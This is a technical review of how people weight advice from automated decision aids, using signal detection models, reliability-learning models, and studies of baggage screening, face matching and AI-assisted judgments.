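The optimal weight for the 93% aid's answer is 2.64 in log odds, which puts the screener's best criteria at ±1.32. For a 75% aid, the weight is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and the best criteria are ±0.55. A screener who believes the 93% aid is right only 75% of the time therefore shifts their criteria 42% as far as they should, and reaches an aided d′ of 2.83 instead of 3.27.

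A screener who believes the aid is 93% reliable but gives its answer 42% of the proper weight would set the same criteria. Both screeners would have the same hit and false alarm rates after each cue, so a researcher can't tell from their answers alone which one has the wrong belief. The criteria that Bartlett and McCarley fitted to their 2017 data, −0.54 and 0.60, are consistent with either screener.

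In a simulated chemical plant task in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, participants judged a highly reliable aid to be 74.64% reliable on average, well below its true reliability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect automation to be flawless and so give its errors too much weight. But participants in the chemical plant task trusted a human helper more than either of two automated ones (average ratings of 79 and 67), so they may instead have expected the machines to be worse from the start.

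### How an estimate changes after each answer

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared seven models of how people learn an aid's reliability, along with a baseline model with no learning. They used data from 240 students in three experiments, two of them from Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*.

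Participants sorted ships on a map into six types. They gave their own answer first, then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After learning whether their answer and the aid's were correct, they used a slider to estimate how likely the aid was to classify the next ship correctly. Each person did this 120 or 160 times. In seven of the eight conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning, in some cases switching between 95% and 55% every 40 ships.

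Let r be the person's estimate after trial t, and let a be 1 if the aid was right on that trial and 0 if it was wrong. In the Bayesian model, every past answer counts equally:

r(t) = (p + number of correct answers) / (p + q + number of answers)

Here p and q express what the person believed beforehand. The delta rule instead moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest result:

r(t) = r(t − 1) + α × [a(t) − r(t − 1)]

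The learning rate, α, sets how far each result moves a person's estimate of the aid's reliability. A result from k trials ago has a weight of α(1 − α)^k, so older results count for less.

In the two-kernel delta rule, the person keeps two estimates of the aid's reliability, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. They report the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, T, in which case they report the fast one. This lets them ignore an isolated error but react quickly when the aid seems to have changed.

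In one condition, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for T. If both estimates start at 90% and the aid makes an error, the slow estimate drops to 87% and the fast one to 59%. The gap is smaller than T, so the person reports 87%. After a second error in a row, the estimates are 85% and 38%. The gap now exceeds T, so the person reports 38%. One correct answer then raises the report to 85%.

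Strickland and colleagues fitted each model to each participant's data and compared the fits using BIC, which, like DIC, penalises models more for having more parameters. The table shows how far each model was behind the best one across the eight conditions.

| Model | How the person forms the estimate | BIC behind the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-kernel delta rule | Slow estimate, or fast one if they differ enough | 0 in seven conditions, 515 in one |
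| Delta rule | Moves part of the way to the latest result | 87 to 728 |
| Recency sampling | Recalls one past result, usually a recent one | 0 to 2171 |
| Last or average | Uses either the latest result or the average of all | 171 to 1790 |
| "If it ain't broke" | Keeps the estimate until it seems wrong, then starts afresh | 346 to 1436 |
| Bayesian | Counts all results equally | 376 to 2645 |
| Contingent sampling | Recalls what followed similar runs of results | 3175 to 5249 |
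| No updating | Never changes the estimate | 274 to 2978 |

The two-kernel rule performed best in all but one condition, and that exception was largely due to a single participant with unusual responses. When Strickland and colleagues excluded this participant, the rule performed best there too. The simple delta rule did less well because a single learning rate couldn't produce both the large reaction to the latest result and the slow drift over the session.

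The Bayesian model assumes that the aid's reliability is constant, but even when reliability stayed at 75% throughout, it was 141 points behind the model with no learning. The way the experimenters arranged the errors made the aid slightly more likely to be right after a mistake than after a correct answer, yet people still reacted strongly to the latest result.

The two-kernel rule fit best overall, but not for everyone. Of the participants, 83% had a clear best-fitting model, and the two-kernel rule was that model for between 17% and 48% of them, depending on the condition. In the condition where reliability fell only from 90% to 70% and then recovered, 47% of those with a clear best-fitting model were best described as not learning. Some of these people may not have been trying.

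Slow learning could explain why people give poor aids too much weight and good ones too little. A learner might start by assuming that an aid is 75% reliable and have a learning rate of 0.01, about the lowest average in these experiments. After 50 trials, this learner would estimate the reliability of a 60% reliable aid at about 69% and that of a 96% reliable aid at about 83%. Someone who acted perfectly on those beliefs would give the poor aid twice the weight it should have and the good aid half the weight it should have.

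Unstable estimates also make it harder to show that people occasionally defer to the aid. If a screener's belief about the aid keeps changing, so does the criterion, and a shifting criterion can look like deference in Tikhomirov and colleagues' mixture model.

### What experience can teach

*Sensitivity* and *calibration* are separate qualities of people's reliability estimates. Someone who estimates that aids with reliabilities of 70%, 80% and 90% are 60%, 70% and 80% reliable is sensitive to the differences between them but badly calibrated. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both qualities while varying how much exposure people had to a decision support system and how noticeable its errors were.

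The number of trials people see matters because a good aid rarely makes errors. In 20 trials with the 93% aid, about one person in four would see no errors and could reasonably conclude that the aid was nearly perfect.

How noticeable the errors are matters most when nobody reveals the right answer. A screener at a real checkpoint might then judge the aid by how often it agreed with them. Our screener agrees with the aid on about 80% of bags, so they would estimate its reliability at 80% and, if they acted on that estimate, make about half of the optimal shift. A screener with a d′ of 1 needs the aid more, but would agree with it on only 67% of bags and make about a quarter of the optimal shift.

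### Drops in reliability that nobody announces

An operator's estimate can also be too high if the aid has become less reliable since they formed it. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied how large a drop in reliability must be before people notice. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable during training. Over the next 100 trials its reliability fell by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had declined. Each person worked through 12 such scenarios.

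Tan and colleagues define the detection threshold as the loss at which the chance of having pressed the button reaches 50%. After 40 trials it was about 10 points for both aids. After 100 trials it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. (The thresholds after 20 trials, 18 and 16 points, are extrapolations beyond the largest loss in the experiment.)

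The lower threshold for the 75% aid looks like better detection, but people also pressed the button more often when nothing had changed. These are the chances, according to the fitted curves, that a typical participant had pressed it by trial 100:

| Actual loss | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

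If a press counts as a Yes and a 5-point loss as the signal, d′ is 0.97 for the 75% aid and 1.50 for the 90% aid. So people were better at telling a real decline from no decline when the aid had started out more reliable, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. Tan and colleagues also suggest that a good start makes people more conservative.

Failing to notice a small drop in the aid's reliability does little harm. If a 90% aid fell to 85% and our screener kept the old criteria of ±1.10, the number of errors in 1,000 bags would rise from 70 to 96. Noticing the drop and adjusting the criteria would prevent only 3 of the 26 extra errors. Those 3 come from following the aid too much, so unnoticed drops can't explain why people usually follow good aids too little.

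### When people know the number

Bartlett and McCarley's participants read that the aid was 93% reliable and saw the right answer after every trial, yet they made only about 48% of the optimal shift. Ignorance of the aid's reliability therefore doesn't seem to explain the shortfall. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber had 36 participants look for financial fraud with a system that highlighted important sources of information. Different groups learned that the system was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or learned nothing about its reliability, and only the 100% group followed it systematically. This is weaker evidence of underuse, since people should sometimes overrule an aid that is 90% reliable.

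But people may not fully believe the reliability they are told. In the third experiment that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed, the instructions gave the aid's past reliability as 90%, but the fitted starting estimates in the three conditions were 84%, 80% and 77%. The slider began at 50% on every trial, which may have lowered the answers. If people really believed 80%, though, they should have given the aid only 63% of the weight appropriate for a 90% reliable aid.

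If the 2017 participants had discounted the stated 93% to the same degree, they would have believed the aid was about 84% reliable and made 63% of the optimal shift. The wrong belief would then account for 37 of the 52 percentage points by which their shift fell short. But they also had 50 practice trials with the aid. With a learning rate of 0.03, their estimate would have risen to 91% by the start of the main block, and the wrong belief would explain only about 11 points. These figures are guesswork because they apply results from one task to another, but they make it unlikely that a wrong belief explains the whole shortfall.

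Chen et al. (2016) point to a "description-experience gap" in decision research, where people choose differently depending on whether they read a probability or learn it from experience. Participants who read the aid's reliability and then watch it perform have both kinds of information, and they may give the printed figure little weight.

Hutchinson and colleagues found more direct evidence that people's beliefs about an aid's reliability don't fully determine whether they accept its advice. People accepted advice more when they judged the aid more reliable than themselves, roughly as Best Decides would suggest, but after a period of low reliability their estimates and their acceptance rates diverged.

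People can also start following an aid more for reasons that have little to do with its reliability. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 participants looked for threats in photographs while doing a tracking task, with an aid that was right on 80 of 100 trials. Nobody told them how reliable it was. Between the first and last quarter of the session, the share of alerts they followed without checking the photographs rose from 29% to 54%. Checking took time away from the tracking task, and their tracking scores rose from 156 to 202 while their detection scores hardly changed. They may have learned that the aid was fairly good, or only that checking hurt their tracking and did little for their detection.

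### Measuring belief and criterion in the same people

To find out how much each cause contributes, an experimenter would need each person's estimate of the aid's reliability, b, as well as their criteria after each cue. With r for the true reliability, three weights can then go on the same scale:

true weight = ln[r / (1 − r)]

believed weight = ln[b / (1 − b)]

weight in use = d′ × (c after No − c after Yes) / 2

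The fraction of the optimal shift that a person makes is the product of two ratios:

in use / true = (believed / true) × (in use / believed)

Suppose our screener uses criteria of ±0.66, half the optimal shift, and estimates the aid's reliability at 85%. The proper weight for the aid's advice is 2.64, the screener's estimate implies a weight of 1.73, and the screener's criteria give it a weight of 1.32. The estimate implies 66% of the proper weight, and the screener applies 76% of that, so the wrong estimate reduces the weight somewhat more than the failure to act on it fully.

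The experimenter should also ask people how accurate they are themselves. A screener with a d′ of 2 who thought it was 3 would set criteria of ±0.88 with the 93% aid, even if they knew exactly how accurate the aid was. If the aid is biased towards Yes or No, the experimenter needs separate estimates of how reliable its Yes and No answers are.

The usual 100 aided trials are too few for this. They include only about three harmless bags that a 93% aid flags, and the criterion after a Yes depends heavily on how the person judges those three. A thousand trials would include about 33. Using numeric readings instead of pictures would help distinguish a small shift in the criterion from occasional deference to the aid, which the formula for the weight in use can't do.

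Even then, a correlation between belief and criterion wouldn't prove that one causes the other, because people who dislike giving up control may both rate the aid lower and follow it less. An experimenter could test for causation by telling some people, chosen at random, that the 93% aid is 75% reliable and telling the rest the truth. The experimenter would need to withhold feedback, so that people kept believing the false figure, and check that the two groups' estimates differed. If everyone acted fully on the figures they were given, the first group's criteria would be about 42% as far apart as the second's. If the criteria were equally far apart in both groups despite the different beliefs, correcting people's estimates would not make them use the aid better.

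## Tests in baggage screening, face matching and AI advice

People in laboratory experiments usually give a good aid too little weight, even when they know how reliable it is. But most participants judged coloured dots, rectangles or numbers. People who search bags or check passport photographs might use an aid better or worse than they did, so researchers have repeated the comparisons in tasks closer to real jobs.

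### Knives in X-ray images

Participants in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* searched colour X-ray images of passengers' bags for a knife. They worked alone and with a 93%-reliable aid that gave its advice as text. The researchers varied when the advice appeared relative to the image, how certain the target was and how often a knife was present across three experiments.

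Performance was similar in all three experiments and came closest to Coin Flip, the least efficient model in the comparison. In the dot task, people with an equally reliable aid had come closest to Probability Matching. For the screener in the running example, Coin Flip predicts a d′ of 2.42, or 113 errors in 1,000 bags, while Probability Matching predicts a d′ of 2.91, or 73 errors.

It isn't clear why people used the aid so much less efficiently here. The search may have been harder, since people also fell further short of the optimum in harder versions of abstract tasks. Searching may also give people a bad reason to overrule the aid. Someone who has looked over the whole bag and found nothing may feel entitled to dismiss an alarm, even though 148 of every 204 such bags in the running example contain a knife.

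Airport screeners face a similar choice when software highlights areas of an X-ray image that could contain explosive material. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, by Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, explains that several countries have introduced such software so that passengers can leave electronic devices in their bags. Leaving devices in bags speeds up the checkpoint but makes the screeners' task harder, so they may need the software's help most on the bags where its errors are hardest to spot.

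### Matching faces

At an automated passport gate, software compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph, and a person deals with the doubtful cases. Carragher and Hancock (2022) studied a simplified version of this job in five experiments, reported in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Participants recruited online saw pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed the same person.

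Everyone judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84, and half of each set were matches. In the second set, some participants saw a simulated recognition system's answer under each pair, while a control group saw only that the system was offline. Carragher and Hancock based the system on a real neural network, which had classified all 168 pairs correctly. To make the simulated system less reliable, they changed some of its answers to errors, mostly on the pairs that were hardest for the network to classify.

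With the best system, which was right on 97.6% of pairs, participants improved from 75% correct to 83%. They still made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, while the system made two. In at least 12 of those 14 errors, participants must have overruled the system when it was right, even though the instructions had told them its true accuracy.

Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the five experiments with a hierarchical signal detection model and found that performance was closest to the predictions of the least efficient models they tested. A rougher calculation from each group's average unaided d′ leads to the same conclusion. In the table, a positive error means the model predicts a higher aided d′ than people achieved.

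| System | Unaided d′ | Aided d′ | Error of optimal Contingent Criterion | Error of Best Decides | Error of Probability Matching | Error of Coin Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6%, plain answer | 1.67 | 2.34 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 1.48 | 0.08 |
| 97.6%, with a similarity score | 1.63 | 2.52 | 1.47 | 1.44 | 1.30 | −0.13 |
| 92.9%, accuracy stated | 1.70 | 2.28 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.07 |
| 92.9%, accuracy not stated | 1.55 | 2.08 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
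| 90.5%, errors on easy pairs | 1.58 | 2.27 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.22 | −0.24 |
| 90.5%, errors on hard pairs | 1.67 | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| 54.8%, accuracy stated | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.66 | −0.60 |
| 54.8%, accuracy not stated | 1.57 | 1.48 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.69 | −0.62 |

Coin Flip's predictions are very accurate for the six good systems but far off for the two poor ones, where it predicts that people will lose almost half of their sensitivity. Their sensitivity fell by less than 0.1, about as much as in the control groups in the same experiments, who had no help. So participants weren't tossing a coin over every disagreement with the system regardless of its quality.

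Even the participants who heard only that the system would be right on "most" trials gave the poor system little weight. They could have noticed how often it agreed with them. Someone who is right on 78% of pairs agrees with the 92.9%-accurate system about 74% of the time, but with the 54.8%-accurate system only about 53% of the time.

Small criterion shifts could also produce these results. To match the aided d′ in the first row, a person would have to make about 16% of the optimal shift, and in the third row about 24%, compared with 48% in the dot task. These percentages assume the system's errors are independent of the person's. But pairs that were difficult for the network tended to be difficult for people too, especially when both photographs showed the same person, so the true percentages are probably somewhat higher.

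People also rely more on a decision aid when they have less time to look. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the recognition system helped participants most when they had the least time. Participants often accepted its wrong labels, and they did worse overall than the system alone.

### Why the face results contradict Best Decides

Best Decides predicts that anyone less sensitive than the system will copy it. People working with the 97.6% system should therefore have reached its d′ of 3.96, but they fell short by 1.62 in one experiment and 1.44 in the other. The model fails only where it predicts that people will give up their own judgment. With the poor systems, it predicts that they will rely on themselves, which is roughly what they did.

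The model also predicts that the weakest participants will gain the most. If everyone ended at 3.96, the correlation between unaided d′ and the gain would be −1. In the first experiment, Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of −0.11, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.17.

Most participants in the experiment with similarity scores must have done something between always copying the system and always ignoring it. Best Decides could explain the average aided d′ if some participants ignored the system because they wrongly thought they were better than it, while the others copied it. The split would have to be 62% ignoring and 38% copying, which would give the aided d′ values a standard deviation of about 1.2. The actual standard deviation was 0.71.

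In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock tried to make it easier for people to work well with the system. One version of the 90.5% accurate system made errors only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help, so participants could have corrected those errors and accepted its other answers. But participants became less accurate on these easy pairs when the system mislabelled them, and they also overruled some of its correct answers. They finished with about 14 errors in 84 pairs, compared with the system's 8.

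When the system was right, it helped most on the hardest pairs. Carragher and Hancock point out that hard pairs leave more room for improvement, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that people deferred when they were unsure. Someone who copied the system on a random third of pairs would also improve most on the hard ones, because they would otherwise make more mistakes there.

### Treating the advice as the thing to detect

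In the models so far, the signal is a knife or a matching face, but in *Beyond AI advice* it is correct advice. A hit is switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and a false alarm is switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The analysis covers only cases where the person and the AI disagree, on the assumption that nobody changes an answer that the AI shares.

With pH for the person's accuracy alone and pA for the AI's, and with independent errors, the accuracy of a person with AI advice is

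accuracy = pH · pA + pH · (1 − pA) · (1 − FAR) + (1 − pH) · pA · HR

The first term covers cases where the person and the advice are both right. The second covers cases where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong and adopts correct advice.

Berger, Analytis, Satopää and Kurvers, who developed this model, applied it to ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found in colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, judging news headlines and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Some participants were specialists, including dermatologists and endoscopists. The AI's accuracy ranged from 52% to 87% and averaged 77%.

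People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. These rates give a sensitivity to the quality of advice of z(0.34) − z(0.20), or about 0.43, and a c of about 0.63, which indicates a clear bias towards rejecting advice.

Someone who can barely tell good advice from bad should mostly go by which is more common. Out of 100 cases, people disagreed with a correct AI about 21 times and with a wrong one about 13 times. With a sensitivity of 0.43, the best c would be ln(13/21)/0.43, or −1.1, which means accepting nearly all opposing advice. People resolved about 17 or 18 of these 34 disagreements correctly, and accepting the AI's answer every time would have resolved 21. (These figures pool tasks in which the AI was much better than people with a few in which it wasn't,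 so they don't support copying every AI.)

If our screener responded to advice at the same rates, the three terms for 1,000 bags would be 785, 45 and 50. The screener would be right on 880 bags, more than the 841 they get right alone but well below the aid's 933.

The Contingent Criterion model uses the abilities of the person and the aid to predict how often the person should accept each answer, whereas this formula requires someone to measure the acceptance rates first. Berger and colleagues report that their model correctly predicted which of two ways of using AI was better in 37 of 41 comparisons, but they had estimated the rates from the same datasets.

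Treating advice as the signal also hides the difference between misses and false alarms. Suppose the screener follows No/No, accepting every opposing Yes from the aid but no opposing No. Half of the correct opposing advice is a Yes, and so is half of the wrong opposing advice, so the screener accepts 50% of each. Yes/Yes and Coin Flip also give acceptance rates of 50%. All three strategies therefore have zero sensitivity to advice and no bias, although No/No stops every disputed bag and Yes/Yes lets every one through. A designer who cares more about missed knives than needless searches would still need a model that treats the knife as the signal.

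### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues propose a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The accuracy of this procedure, if everyone's errors are independent and both people are equally good, is

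accuracy = pH · pA + pH · (1 − pA) · pH + (1 − pH) · pA · pH

In the formula, the second person's accuracy replaces the first person's skill at judging advice. For two screeners like ours and the usual aid, it gives 95.7%, slightly better than the 94.9% a single screener could reach with perfect criteria, because the second screener adds new evidence.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure in the ten datasets by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, with an interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The gain ranged by dataset from 0.2 points for beer reviews to 6.6 points for fake hotel reviews.

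When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, a second person acting as tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people adopted correct advice. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The errors weren't independent, since the tiebreaker would otherwise have been equally likely to be right in both situations. The tiebreaker often got the same cases wrong as the AI, even though the first person had got them right.

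The procedure needs a second human judgment in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in about 34% on average. Each additional correct decision therefore requires roughly eight extra judgments, which may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for a beer review. The comparison slightly favours the tree, because people with AI advice had no second person to help them.

The gain in accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. With a tiebreaker from the top group, a person from the bottom group scored 17 points higher than with AI advice, and a person from the top group scored 5.6 points higher. Everyone did slightly worse than with advice when the tiebreaker came from the bottom group. A hospital could therefore have junior staff judge every case and senior staff judge only the disputed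 ones.

The tree can fail when people are close to guessing. In the hotel-review task, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time. When the tiebreaker is right only half the time, the procedure is equivalent to Coin Flip, and its expected accuracy is about 69%, the average of the two. The tree still did better than people who saw only the AI's answer, because they seldom followed that answer. But participants who also learned how accurate the AI was beat the tree by 6 percentage points. Participants who received certain explanations with the advice also beat it, by smaller margins.

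Explanations made less difference elsewhere. The tree was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons in which the AI also explained its answers, and the explanations didn't consistently help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

### When accepting advice saves work

People who follow advice too readily may be making a sensible choice about effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model someone who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the case alone. A correct decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the case takes effort worth λ. The expected values are

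accept: pA · γ − (1 − pA) · β

solve: pH · γ − (1 − pH) · β − λ

Here pA and pH are the chances of being right on this particular case. Accepting is at least as good as solving when

pA ≥ pH − λ / (γ + β)

If deciding takes no effort, this rule is Best Decides applied case by case. Otherwise, people should sometimes accept the AI's answer even when it is less likely to be right than their own. Suppose a screener gains one point for a correct decision, loses one for a wrong decision and would give up 0.2 points to avoid examining a bag. A correct decision is worth two points more than a wrong one, so the aid can be less accurate than the screener by 0.2/2, or 10 percentage points. A screener who would be right 84% of the time should then accept the answer of any aid that is right at least 74% of the time. If the aid's accuracy is between 74% and 84%, the screener is better off accepting its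 answer, but the airport gets a less accurate decision. Telling the screener how reliable the aid is wouldn't help, since the rule already assumes that they know.

An employer could offset the cost of effort with a bonus, θ, for solving a case correctly without accepting the AI's answer. The condition for accepting then becomes

pA ≥ pH + (θ · pH − λ) / (γ + β)

and the head start disappears when θ = λ/pH. In the example, the bonus would have to be about 0.24 points. A larger bonus would make people solve cases that they should leave to the AI.

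Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. A third earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another third earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. The rest earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the picture themselves and the AI was unsure about it.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
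|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people are better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct where the AI is better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

Paying for independent work on every picture made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers and slightly lowered their accuracy. Under the model, this bonus was too large because a correct answer paid twice as much if the person solved the picture. Even someone who ignored effort should therefore have accepted the AI's answer only if it was at least twice as likely as their own to be right. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one point overall and by more than seven points on the pictures where people had the advantage over the AI.

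The acceptance rates exaggerate how independent people became. Participants could see the AI's answer before choosing to solve a picture, and some admitted choosing to solve it only for the bonus and then entering the AI's answer. Participants chose to solve the picture and gave the same answer as the AI in 45% of trials when every picture carried a bonus, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of them probably reached that answer on their own, but the copying helps explain how people could "accept" less advice from a superior AI and still get more answers right.

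Effort can't fully explain how people use aids. Carragher and Hancock's participants received £2.50 whatever they answered, so money gave them no reason to do more than copy the system, yet they frequently overruled it. Perhaps they enjoyed the task, or felt that copying would be cheating. The effort model fits better when looking takes time away from something else, as it did under Holstein and colleagues' five-minute limit and in Schuler and Yang's tracking task. It could also explain why people rely more on a face recognition system under time pressure, but having less time also makes their own judgments worse, which is a good reason to follow the system even if they don't mind the effort.

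### What a first answer changes

A straightforward way to tell whether people followed advice is to ask for an answer first, show the advice and then let them revise. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* and point out that it can't measure reliance on trials where the first answer already matches the advice. On those trials, the person may have ignored the advice or been ready to follow it.

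But asking people for their own answer first also changes the decision. They have already made the effort of judging the case, so λ no longer favours the AI, and they should accept its answer only if it is at least as likely to be right as their own. They have also committed to an answer and may not want to back down. Both effects make people follow advice less, so experiments that do this will tend to find disuse and miss the kind of over-following that Holstein and colleagues describe.

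This matters for Berger and colleagues' figures of 34% and 80%. In six of their ten datasets, the same people judged each case both without and with the AI's advice. In the colonoscopy study, the two judgments were at least two weeks apart. Doctors who look at the same video again sometimes change their minds without advice, and some of those changes will happen to agree with the AI.

In the other four datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer the acceptance rates. If 40% of the people without AI disagreed with its answer on a case, but only 30% of those with AI did, the inferred acceptance rate was 10/40, or 25%. If everyone without AI already agreed with the AI, there was no disagreement to resolve, but Berger and colleagues set the rate to zero. Any such cases kept in the average make people look more resistant to advice than they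 were.

Even the answers people give before seeing advice on a case may soon depend on advice about earlier cases. In a study by von Felten and colleagues, 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with AI advice. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases. The researchers noticed that repeated advice could affect participants' later unaided answers, so they added the trial number to their analysis to track this.

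If a screener's first answers move towards the aid's in this way, the screener and the aid will disagree less often, and an experimenter who counts only changed answers will miss part of the aid's influence. Carragher and Hancock avoided this problem by measuring unaided performance before anyone saw the system's answers. But this meant they couldn't tell what each participant would have said about a given pair of faces without the system's help.
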